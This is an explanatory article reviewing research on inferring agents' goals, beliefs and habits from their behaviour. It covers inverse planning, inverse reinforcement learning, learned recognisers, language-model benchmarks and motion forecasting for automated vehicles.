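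People did not always weigh effort as strictly as the model did. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower before going to the tree. People saw this as strong evidence of helping. In the model, it was not, because the small agent was already close to the flower and the large one could have avoided the effort.

Ullman and colleagues' model also includes only one level of reasoning about others. The large agent predicts what the small one will do, but the small one assumes that others move more or less at random. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where each agent responds to what it expects the other to do, as when two drivers meet at a junction.

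### Acting on a false belief

The models so far assume that the actor knows its surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer space. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, then turns back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared in the scene.

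To reach this conclusion, an observer has to consider combinations of beliefs and desires. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation)

The percept is what the actor can see from where it stands. The first factor on the right covers planning, the second covers how the actor revises its belief, the third covers what is in its line of sight, and the last is the prior. For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation as the actor moves and sees more.

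The first experiment used 73 scenarios like the student's, with 16 participants. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of initial beliefs. For a version that assumed the actor already knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. So ignoring false beliefs also made the inferences about desires worse. A rule based on movement alone did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

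In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to work out their locations from the actor's search. They knew the actor's order of preference, and that either of its two favourite carts might be closed. If the actor looked at the cart to the north, then checked the west and returned north, people inferred that its favourite cart was in the west but closed. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumed the actor had full knowledge. An automated car could use the same reasoning when a van ahead brakes for no visible reason, since the van's driver may have seen a child who is hidden from the car by the van.

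An observer who is wrong about what another agent knows can infer the wrong goal. Suppose a driver is going either to a school beyond some roadworks or to a garden centre just before them, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. The observer knows the road is closed and sees the driver turn into it. A driver going to the garden centre would turn in with probability 0.6. A driver going to the school would do so with probability 0.8 if unaware of the closure, but only 0.05 if aware of it.

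An observer that assumes the driver knows about the closure gives the school a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6), or 8%. If it instead allows a 50% chance that the driver doesn't know, the likelihood for the school is the average of 0.8 and 0.05, or 0.425, and the probability of the school rises to 41%. The probability that the driver doesn't know about the closure also rises, from 50% to 68%. The turn is still ambiguous, which is reasonable, but the observer no longer treats a turn that may come from ignorance as strong evidence of a different destination.

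Allowing for false beliefs makes the set of possibilities much larger, because the observer must combine each goal with each belief the actor might hold. Baker and colleagues could calculate good approximate plans for their small campuses, but finding exact optimal plans under uncertainty is infeasible in general. Their actors were also rational given what they believed. The analysis left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational actor.

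### Errors that repeat

Some actors know the facts and still choose badly, often by repeating the same mistake. The softmax rule, the formula that turns the values of actions into probabilities, treats errors as random and independent. Suppose a driver going to the school always takes a particular wrong turning. If the observer gives that turning a probability of 0.1 under the school goal and 0.3 under another goal, one occurrence favours the other goal by 3 to 1. Five occurrences favour it by 243 to 1, so more data makes the observer more certain of the wrong goal.

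One approach is to model the agent's limitations. Bounded rationality is the idea that an agent chooses sensibly within limits on its time, memory and foresight. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes several models of this kind. In two 2015 papers, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred an agent's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. That same year, Hula, Montague and Dayan had agents in simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponents planned.

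A short-sighted planner looks a limited number of steps ahead and chooses the best action it finds. Suppose a driver takes a road that points straight at the school but ends at a river. A driver going to the school would not take that road after checking the whole route, so an observer that assumes full planning will infer that the driver lives on the dead-end road. An observer that also considers short-sighted drivers keeps the school as a possibility. If the driver then turns round at the river and tries the next road towards the school, the short-sighted explanation becomes much more likely. With five candidate goals and four possible planning depths, the observer has 20 combinations to compare. It can only recognise biases that its designer included.

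### Becoming less confident when behaviour is erratic

Another fix is to make the observer less certain when it sees an error, without explaining the error. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that Ramírez and Geffner's formula sometimes makes the observer more certain instead. If an actor wastes the same amount of effort whichever goal it has, the formula gives the leading goal a higher probability.

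Suppose the cost differences for two goals are 0 and 2, and beta is 1. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)) gives likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.12, so the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the first goal. If the actor then walks in a pointless loop that adds 10 to both differences, both likelihoods become tiny, but the odds increase to more than 7 to 1. This happens because the 1 in the denominator, which had kept the two likelihoods closer together, hardly matters once the exponentials are large.

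Mirroring's ratio formula has a different fault. It divides the length of the shortest path to a goal by the length of the shortest path that includes the observations. If two goals are 10 and 20 units away and the actor wastes 5 units, the scores are 10/15 and 20/25, or 0.67 and 0.80. The formula ranks the further goal as more likely because the 5 wasted units are a smaller share of the longer path.

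Masters and Sardina replace Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood with exp(−β × Δ) and calculate β from the actor's behaviour. They compute mirroring's ratio for every goal and use the highest as a measure of the actor's rationality. This measure is 1 if the path is efficient for at least one goal, and falls if the path is wasteful for all of them. They then raise it to a chosen power to get β. If the highest ratio is 0.5 and the power is 2, β is 0.25, and a cost difference of 2 between two goals gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 when β is 1.

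In one of their examples, an actor takes an efficient path towards one of three goals and then keeps looping back to the same point. The new formula gives the leading goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit to that point, 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, almost an even split among the three. The formula always ranks the goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's, so it can prevent overconfidence but can't correct a wrong answer.

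They also state a theorem that the probabilities of any two distinguishable goals move closer together whenever behaviour becomes less efficient for every goal. Their own example of a zigzagging path contradicts it. Between two points on that path, the costs increase for all three goals and beta falls from 0.17 to 0.15, yet the leading goal's probability rises from 0.39 to 0.60. This can happen because the waste differs between goals, so a new movement can raise the observer's confidence in one goal by more than the lower beta reduces it. When the waste is the same for every goal, the leading goal's probability falls, but the probabilities of the other goals can still move apart. In the looping example, the gap between the second and third goals widens, from probabilities of 0.02 and almost zero on the first visit to 0.29 and 0.13 on the second.

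The probabilities still depend on whether the map is in metres or miles, because changing the unit changes the cost differences but not beta. The measure also doesn't distinguish a confused actor from one with a settled habit. Someone who always walks to the shops through a park takes an inefficient route but is easy to predict.

### Learning the habit from examples

*GRAIL* uses such habits. For each candidate goal, it trains a separate policy on examples of an actor pursuing that goal. When the observer sees a new path, it compares each observed action with the action each policy predicts and chooses the goal with the smallest average squared difference. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, learns to copy the example actions directly. The observer doesn't need to run a planner or assume that the actor is efficient.

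The paper reports that this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 when behaviour was systematically biased. The detailed results support this figure. GRAIL scored 1.0 after seeing between 20% and 40% of the path, while a recogniser that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between about 0.3 and 0.5.

However, the test was easy for GRAIL. It used a single grid with two goals, and the experimenters created the bias. The actor always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other, so its first move revealed the goal to any observer that knew the habit. GRAIL had learned the habit from examples that the other recogniser did not have. The result shows that knowing an actor's habits can be very useful, but it gives little evidence of how well GRAIL would learn the less regular habits of real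 people.

Results on the other tests were more mixed. When the actor made unnecessary turns on its way to one of six goals, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 with 30% of the path visible, against 0.57 for the trial-and-error recogniser. When the actor took the shortest path, the recogniser did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.79 for behavioural cloning. Two versions of GRAIL that also practise in the environment during training scored 0.92 and 0.89 on the shortest paths.

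GRAIL needs examples labelled with the correct goal, and its tests kept the environment's rules the same. If the park closes, a policy that has learned to copy someone's walk through it may not make a useful prediction. An inverse planner that models the person as wanting to reach the shops and liking parks can work out another route. But the planner must separate what the person wants from how they choose, and there are proofs that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

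### Can behaviour alone reveal a goal?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a more general version of goal inference, the observer tries to recover a reward function rather than choose from a list of goals. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the actor wants it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so the observer may be unable to identify the actor's reward function even if it knows what the actor would do in every state.

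Let V be the total future reward an actor can expect from each state if it keeps following its observed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function that depends only on the state. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the chosen action leads to an expected V at least as high as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because V is then zero everywhere and every action is equally good. A driver who reaches the school each afternoon could therefore be indifferent to everything. More plausibly, the driver might value the school alone, or might also enjoy one of the streets on the way.

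Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out reward functions that make every policy equally good, but it adds no evidence about the actor. Observing the actor in varied environments does add evidence. If the usual street closes and the driver takes another one to the school, the school explains the behaviour better than the street does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for actors who choose with a known kind of randomness, a reward function can be identified up to a constant by observing the actor in sufficiently different environments or with two different levels of concern for the future. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change what the actor prefers.

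Armstrong and Mindermann show that this solution fails if the observer doesn't know how the actor makes decisions. They divide an actor into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. The driver who goes to the school might want to be there and plan well, or might want to be anywhere else and plan as badly as possible. Seeing more journeys doesn't help, because both explanations fit all of them.

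Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior cannot distinguish their goals from the exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any sensible explanation still predicts the same behavior if one reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest, and this adds very little to the program. Other explanations that people would reject are close to the shortest possible. One gives the person a reward of 1 for whichever action they actually take and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, so nothing they do can count as an error.

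The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational. This makes the conjecture plausible, though the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

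Neither result stops an observer from predicting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the actor will do, and show that the goal is still undetermined. A car that only has to avoid a collision can use a reliable forecast of the other car's path without knowing what its driver wants. Not knowing the goal is a serious problem for a system that acts on someone's behalf, because the system could serve the opposite of what they want.

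Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. A designer could try to build these into an observer. They consider it promising to start with a slightly noisy rational planner and adjust it to fit a systematically biased actor. But the assumptions may not suit every actor. For example, people's shared sense of what others want is a poor guide to a trading program whose designer gave it an unusual objective.

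Extra assumptions can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture fully. Observing the actor in new situations can expose some mistakes, such as an incorrect estimate of how far ahead it plans, but it can't test the assumption that people generally try to get what they want. Someone with the opposite goals who generally acted against them would behave the same way.

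Every method here that infers a goal from a model of planning depends most on the assumption that the actor is rational. Lowering beta relaxes this assumption, but any positive value still means that the actor favours better actions. These methods also depend heavily on the list of candidate goals, which excludes most of the strange rewards that would also fit the actor's behaviour. In the food-truck experiments, for example, the model included the assumptions that the student was looking for lunch and preferred not to walk further than necessary. Without them, his walk round the building would fit a wish for exercise just as well as a wish for Mexican food. GRAIL doesn't require the actor to be rational, but somebody still has to label its examples with the actor's goals, and that person must either know the goals from another source or make the same assumptions.

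## Can learned models and language models recognise goals?

A recogniser can learn from records of past behaviour instead of calculating what a sensible actor would do. The designer collects sequences of actions, labels each one with the actor's goal, and trains a model to predict the label from part of the sequence. The designer doesn't have to write down the preconditions and effects of every action, and the trained model can infer a goal without running a planner. But its accuracy depends on how closely new actors resemble those in the training data. Because a large language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, an observer can instead describe the problem to it in writing and ask for the goal.

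### Training on past behaviour

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* presents GRNet, a recurrent neural network. It reads only the names of the observed actions, one at a time, and carries information forward from each to the next. It gives every fact that could belong to a goal a score between 0 and 1, and the observer adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal. In one example, the actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The network gives "C is on B" a score of 1.000 and "F is on C" a score of 0.017, so the goal that combines them gets 1.017. A rival goal, with G on H and H on F, gets 0.003.

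The network scores individual facts, so it can handle any list of goals made from those facts. But adding the scores can favour goals with many facts. Five facts scoring 0.3 each total 1.5, which beats the 1.4 from two facts scoring 0.7 each.

GRNet was trained on 55,000 examples in each of six planning domains. With 30% of the actions visible, it identified 53% to 77% of goals, depending on the domain, compared with 39% to 69% for landmark counting. With 70% visible, GRNet identified 83% to 96% and landmark counting 76% to 90%. GRNet took 0.06 seconds per problem and landmark counting took 1.16 seconds. Half of the test plans came from a planner that had produced none of the training data. This made little difference, so the network had not just learned patterns specific to one planner.

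GRNet needs a lot of training data. In one domain, a network trained on a fifth of the examples was right less than 40% of the time, even with 70% of the actions visible. GRNet also can't handle actions or facts that never appeared in training. Its designers generated the examples with a planner, which needs the description of the environment that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. Without that description, a designer would need tens of thousands of labelled recordings of real behaviour.

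In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza trained networks on simulated journeys to five possible destinations. A network that read the map as an image was more accurate than Masters and Sardina's shortcut, which compares distances to each goal. Maynard and colleagues suspect the network did better because the program generating the journeys kept choosing the same route when several were equally good, and the network learned which one.

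They consider this an advantage, since people also tend to take the same road when another would do. That is reasonable if the observer will be watching the people it trained on, but a network trained on commuters may misread a delivery driver. When a network was trained across many maps, its early predictions were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five destinations. On a known map, the fastest network was no faster than the shortcut, and both took about ten millionths of a second per prediction. On other planning problems, a network was much faster, taking about a millisecond where Ramírez and Geffner's method took minutes or even hours.

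A network trained to choose among fixed goals also needs retraining when the set of goals changes. *GRAML* avoids this by training a network to measure the similarity between action sequences. The network converts each sequence into a list of numbers, and training moves two lists closer if their sequences lead to the same goal and further apart if they don't. When somebody adds a recipe to a kitchen's cookbook, the observer needs only one example of a cook making it, which it can compare with what it sees. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a harder version of the problem, in which the environment changes as well as the goals.

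### Learning what an actor believes

A network can also learn to infer false beliefs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who chose among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed. Their network estimated a pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and destination from ten earlier journeys, five recent ones and part of the current one. The recent journeys matter because someone who has stopped visiting a favourite café may think it has closed.

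Halfway along the path, the network identified the destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for inverse planning with a good model of how the pedestrians moved. Given the complete path, the network was right 55.6% of the time and inverse planning 93.1%. The network often predicted the wrong destination even when the pedestrian had arrived, because it averages information from every position on the path, which dilutes the last one.

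The network did about as well on pedestrians it had never seen, at 56.9% with the complete path, and reached 51.9% on familiar pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs. However, all the pedestrians followed nearly shortest paths in the same simulator, so the tests varied what they wanted and believed but not how they chose a route. Training also used the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs, which the simulator could supply but recordings of real people would not. The inferred beliefs contributed little to predicting destinations, since the accuracy of a version of the network without them differed by no more than one percentage point.

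### Asking a language model

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão et al., May 2026) compares four language models with landmark counting. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples. Each prompt described the available actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to assign every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, name the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning.

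The problems came from four domains. Blocks World, in which the actor stacks lettered blocks, had about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus, which concerns a student's activities, had two. Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots each had about seven. A complete plan in Dock-Worker Robots averaged 52 actions. There were 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action visible. The table shows how often the goals each recogniser named included the true one, the average number of goals it named, and its precision at the lowest and highest levels of observation.

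| Recogniser | 10% of plan | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals named (10% / 100%) | Precision (10% / 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 / 1.2 | 39.4% / 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 96.9% | 4.9 / 1.3 | 27.6% / 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 / 1.3 | 14.9% / 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 4.1 / 1.8 | 16.4% / 32.1% |
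| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.0% / 23.9% |

Accuracy alone is misleading, because a recogniser that named every candidate goal would score 100%. With a tenth of the plan visible, GPT-OSS-20B was much more accurate than landmark counting, but it named almost five goals per problem. In one case it labelled the observed actions impossible and gave every goal the same score, which accuracy counts as a correct answer. Precision corrects for this by measuring the chance that a goal picked at random from those named is the right one. Landmark counting had higher precision with a tenth of the plan visible, but GPT-OSS-20B overtook it once the whole plan was visible.

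GPT-4o used some of the evidence, though poorly. Its accuracy was almost the same with the whole plan as with a tenth of it, but it named fewer than half as many goals with the whole plan, and dropping goals at random would have reduced its accuracy to about 19%. Gusmão and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to update on what it saw. In Dock-Worker Robots, it named 1.9 of about 7.3 goals with the whole plan visible and was right 25% of the time, which is what random choice would achieve. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, which has nothing to do with knowledge of the domain. Shuffling the candidates would show how much of its stable performance came from their order.

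When every action is visible, the task requires almost no inference, because a simple program could carry out the actions and check which candidate goal is true at the end. Errors at this level therefore suggest that the models failed to track the state correctly. In one problem, GPT-5.4 was given every action but got the final stack of ten blocks wrong.

GPT-OSS-20B, which ran on the experimenters' own computer, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and one likely reason is that it produced more text. It generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, against roughly 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. All the models filled in the same short form, so most of GPT-OSS-20B's text was probably reasoning before the answer. The comparison may therefore reflect the value of that reasoning more than the models' knowledge. Qwen 3.5-9B's scores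 mostly reflect failures to produce a usable answer, and it often returned nothing at all.

The prompt also didn't explain that some actions might be missing, so models treated sequences with ordinary gaps as impossible. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best language models can do now.

### Inferring a goal in time to help

An assistant working alongside someone has to update its estimate of their goal after every action, and it can do harm by changing that estimate too often. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a grid where a simulated person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. The assistant had to infer which two and help. The paper measured speedup, where 20% means the person would have taken 20% longer alone.

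GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. Two much smaller Qwen models also produced almost no speedup at first, but reached 23.0% and 24.5% after training with a method called MindZero.

MindZero trains a model to infer goals without goal labels. The model proposes several goals and gives each a probability, and a planner calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each one. The reward is higher when the model gives more probability to goals that make those actions likely, with a bonus for spreading probability over several goals. The planner reintroduces the assumption that people act efficiently, and this model of rational behaviour replaces human labelling.

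The comparison on the grid was uneven because only the trained models' prompt included the fact that the person always went to the nearer object first. The gap mostly closed in a simulated household, where a language model replaced the planner during training. The best MindZero model achieved a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. Limiting the MindZero model to one goal at a time cut its speedup to 10.3%, which suggests that it helps to consider several possible goals at once. When 12 people did household tasks in the simulator, MindZero achieved a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

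### Inferring a hidden role

Language models can also try to infer intentions from what others say. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a word game for six players. Five receive the same word, such as "banana", and the spy receives a related one, such as "apple", but nobody knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence, without lying, and then everyone votes to remove a player. The spy wins if they survive until only two players remain, or if the vote is tied three rounds in a row.

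A basic agent read the descriptions and went straight to giving its own and voting. A role-inferring agent first considered who the spy was, including whether it was the spy itself. A more elaborate version also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether other players' descriptions fitted its own word. Quan and colleagues tested each type with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Medium and Mixtral-8x22B, and ran 30 games for each pairing of agent types with each model.

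As spies, the basic agents won 9.58% of games, the role-inferring agents won 13.75%, and those with the theorem prover won 17.08%. The design implies that each type played 240 games, so these are 23, 33 and 41 wins. The difference between the basic agents and those with the theorem prover is unlikely to be due to chance, but the eight extra wins that separate the theorem-prover agents from the role-inferring agents could easily be.

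If votes removed players at random, the spy would survive to the last two in one game out of three. The spies won much less often than that, so the other players were picking up evidence from the descriptions. A spy's win rate measures inference less directly, because a spy wins by sounding like everybody else. The study's second measure has the same weakness, since it scores descriptions on how closely they resemble the majority's word and the other players' descriptions, not on whether the agent guessed the roles correctly. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their game reduces intention to which of two similar words a player holds.

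### Goals a user has not stated

People often tell an assistant only part of what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

They tested whether language models could find such unstated goals in 500 planning problems from five domains. In each problem, they removed one to five facts from the user's goal. The model saw the remaining goal, the true starting state, the starting state the user mistakenly assumed, and the plan the user expected. That plan would achieve the hidden goals but also have side effects, and the model had to tell the two apart. For example, if a plan for a planetary rover includes calibrating its camera for a target, the user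 probably wants a picture of that target.

Qwen3.5-27B did best, finding 44% to 75% of the hidden facts, depending on the domain. However, it found all of them without adding any unwanted ones in only 15% to 56% of problems, and Gemma-4-26B did so in 8% to 32%. No model's response included a clarifying question, but the prompts called directly for an answer, so this is weak evidence of how the models behave in conversation.

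In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions of a simulated user, which was another language model that knew the true goals. The share of Blocks World problems in which Gemma got every goal correct rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share in the rover domain fell from 52% to 37%. Averaged over the domains, the share of Qwen's answers that included unwanted goals rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated user caused some of the errors by giving false information, and at other times it listed the goals, leaving nothing to infer. Real users might do either, but this experiment didn't measure how often.

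### Does a written explanation show how the model reached its answer?

In Gusmão and colleagues' study, the explanation came after the scores, so it can't have influenced them, and it often didn't match them. GPT-4o once wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a particular block when several did. In another problem, it gave every candidate the same score but listed facts that distinguished them. Even an explanation that fits the scores may be a plausible justification rather than the reason for them.

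Asking for the explanation first would let it affect the answer and might improve accuracy, but Gusmão and colleagues leave this for future work. It still wouldn't show that the answer depended on the stated reasons. A better test is to change a supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. Doering and colleagues could do this because their network predicts a pedestrian's destination partly from its own estimates of the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. When they replaced the estimated preferences halfway along the path with a preference for one category of place, such as somewhere to eat, the predicted probability of that category rose by 0.34 on average. When they changed the estimated beliefs so that the true destination was marked as closed, the network became less likely to predict it. These estimates therefore influence the answer, although the network was often wrong about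 which places a pedestrian believed to be closed.

Designers can also divide the task into steps that an observer can check. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did. This follows the logic of inverse planning, and an observer can see a mistaken prediction before it affects the result. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that uses an ordinary program to track the state. With three calls to a language model, the system outperformed others that used about ten times as much computation on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Such a program would have worked out the ten-block stack correctly, and anyone could have checked its record of each move.

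## How do automated vehicles predict what other road users will do?

An automated vehicle has to predict how nearby road users will move and update those predictions several times a second. Engineers call this motion forecasting and mostly use learned models for it. The models typically predict where a road user will be over the next six to eleven seconds, without predicting the purpose of the journey.

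### From sensors to a plan

Suppose again that an automated car is approaching a side road where another car is waiting to pull out. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) describes a common design that divides the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception software detects the waiting car in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It links the detections into a track of the car's position, speed and heading, and classifies the object as a car. The predictor combines this track with those of other road users, a map of the lanes and the state of any traffic lights. It produces several paths the waiting car might take, each weighted by how likely it is. The planner uses these predictions to choose the automated car's path.

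Some predictors represent a goal explicitly. TNT and DenseTNT, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Mode-as-Sequence*, first score a set of candidate endpoints and then predict a path to each. For the waiting car, the endpoints might include a spot in each lane of the main road and the spot where it is now. These are goals only in a narrow sense, since they are places the car might be in a few seconds, not the school it is heading for. The method also depends on a good endpoint being among the candidates, much as goal recognition depends on the true goal being on the list.

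Most newer networks predict paths directly. A typical one has a fixed number of output slots, often 64, each producing a path and a weight. The slots have no labels such as "turning left", although an engineer can usually tell the manoeuvre from the path. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has studied a different design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues treat movement rather like text. At each time step, their network chooses a small displacement for each of eight road users from a fixed vocabulary, then uses those choices to predict the next step. Running it repeatedly gives a range of possible futures.

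### How researchers score a forecast

A recording shows only one of the paths a road user might have taken, so benchmarks usually accept six predicted paths and score the closest. The minimum final displacement error, or minFDE, is the distance between the road user's true final position and the nearest of the six predicted endpoints. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted endpoint falls within a set area around the true one. For Argoverse 2, a public set of driving recordings, that area is a circle with a radius of 2 metres (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*).

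Neither score uses the weights. In this example with invented numbers, two predictors give the same six paths for the waiting car, which then turns left briskly.

| Predicted path | Endpoint error | Weight from predictor A | Weight from predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left briskly | 0.8 m | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Turns left slowly | 3 m | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Turns right | 28 m | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Stays where it is | 20 m | 0.10 | 0.75 |
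| Creeps forward and stops | 18 m | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reverses | 24 m | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Both predictors have a minFDE of 0.8 metres and no misses. But A gives an 85% chance that the car will pull out and B gives 15%, so a planner relying on B would have much less reason to slow down. If the benchmark scored only each predictor's most likely path, A's error would still be 0.8 metres and B's would be 20 metres.

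Argoverse 2 partly corrects for this with a score called Brier-minFDE. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) explains that this score adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the weight of the closest path. A scores 0.8 + 0.4² = 0.96 and B scores 0.8 + 0.95² = 1.70. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so even the worst weighting adds no more to the score than an extra metre of endpoint error would.

It takes many events to tell whether B's weights were wrong, because an unlikely outcome can happen even when the weights are right. If cars waiting in similar positions stay put three times out of four, B's probabilities are closer than A's to how often things happen. B is then better calibrated, even though it did worse in this case.

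The gap between the best path and the most heavily weighted one is also large in real results. Wang, Pan and Liu (2026), in *IMR*, report one of the most accurate predictors on Argoverse 2. The closest of its six paths ended 1.08 metres from the true position on average, but its top-weighted path ended 3.54 metres away. All six paths missed in 12% of cases, while the top-weighted path missed in 51%. Many of those misses would be harmless, since a car that travels 0.4 metres per second faster than forecast will be more than 2 metres ahead after six seconds, which counts as a miss.

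### Why the weights are often poor

A common training method, winner-take-all, compares all of a network's predicted paths with the recorded one and improves only the closest. This stops the paths from becoming identical, but *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also splits a single manoeuvre across many paths. Suppose a right turn has a probability of 60%, and the network divides it equally among 20 paths. Each gets 3%, so a single path for staying put, with 10%, ranks above all of them. A planner that kept only the top few paths could discard the most likely manoeuvre.

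Wu and colleagues tested this with Wayformer, a network that predicts 64 paths. On nuScenes, another public dataset, the closest of the five highest-weighted paths ended 8.29 metres from the true position on average. Grouping neighbouring paths into five clusters and using the centre of each cut the error to 3.05 metres. Retraining only the path weights, so that neighbouring paths shared the credit for a match, cut the error from 8.29 to 5.70 metres. But on Waymo's data, the same retraining reduced the error by only about 6% and raised the miss rate from 70% to 76%.

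Choosing predictions that improve one score can also worsen another. Knoche and colleagues trained a network, DONUT-NLL, to predict a full probability distribution and then selected six paths from that distribution in two ways. On Waymo's benchmark, spreading the paths out gave a miss rate of 9.0% and a minFDE of 1.33 metres, while selecting them to minimise distance gave 12.0% and 1.03 metres. The difference was much larger on soft mAP, Waymo's main ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards giving the highest weights to paths that end in the right area. The spread-out paths scored 0.50 and the others 0.16.

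Knoche and colleagues argue that researchers should train networks to produce good probabilities and choose the six paths afterwards. This makes sense for driving, because a planner needs an estimate of how likely a collision is. Soft mAP doesn't fully test how good the probabilities are, since it depends only on the order of the weights, and halving every weight would leave the score unchanged.

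### Merges and crossings

Predicting each road user separately can produce combinations that almost never happen. Suppose two cars reach a merge together, and in recordings of similar scenes each goes first half the time while the other gives way. Separate forecasts correctly give each car a 50% chance of going first. But a planner that multiplies these probabilities will calculate a 25% chance of both going first and a 25% chance of both waiting. A joint forecast avoids this by assigning probabilities to what the two cars do together, with 50% for each order.

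Combining separate forecasts for each road user into scenes soon becomes unmanageable, since 64 paths for each of two cars make 4,096 pairs. Zhou, Hu and colleagues instead trained a network to produce six complete scenes, each with a path for every road user and a single weight (*Parallel ModeSeq*, 2025). Their method won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting two interacting road users. Under the rules in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a forecast is correct only if both paths in the same scene end close enough to the true positions, so a predictor can't combine paths from different scenes.

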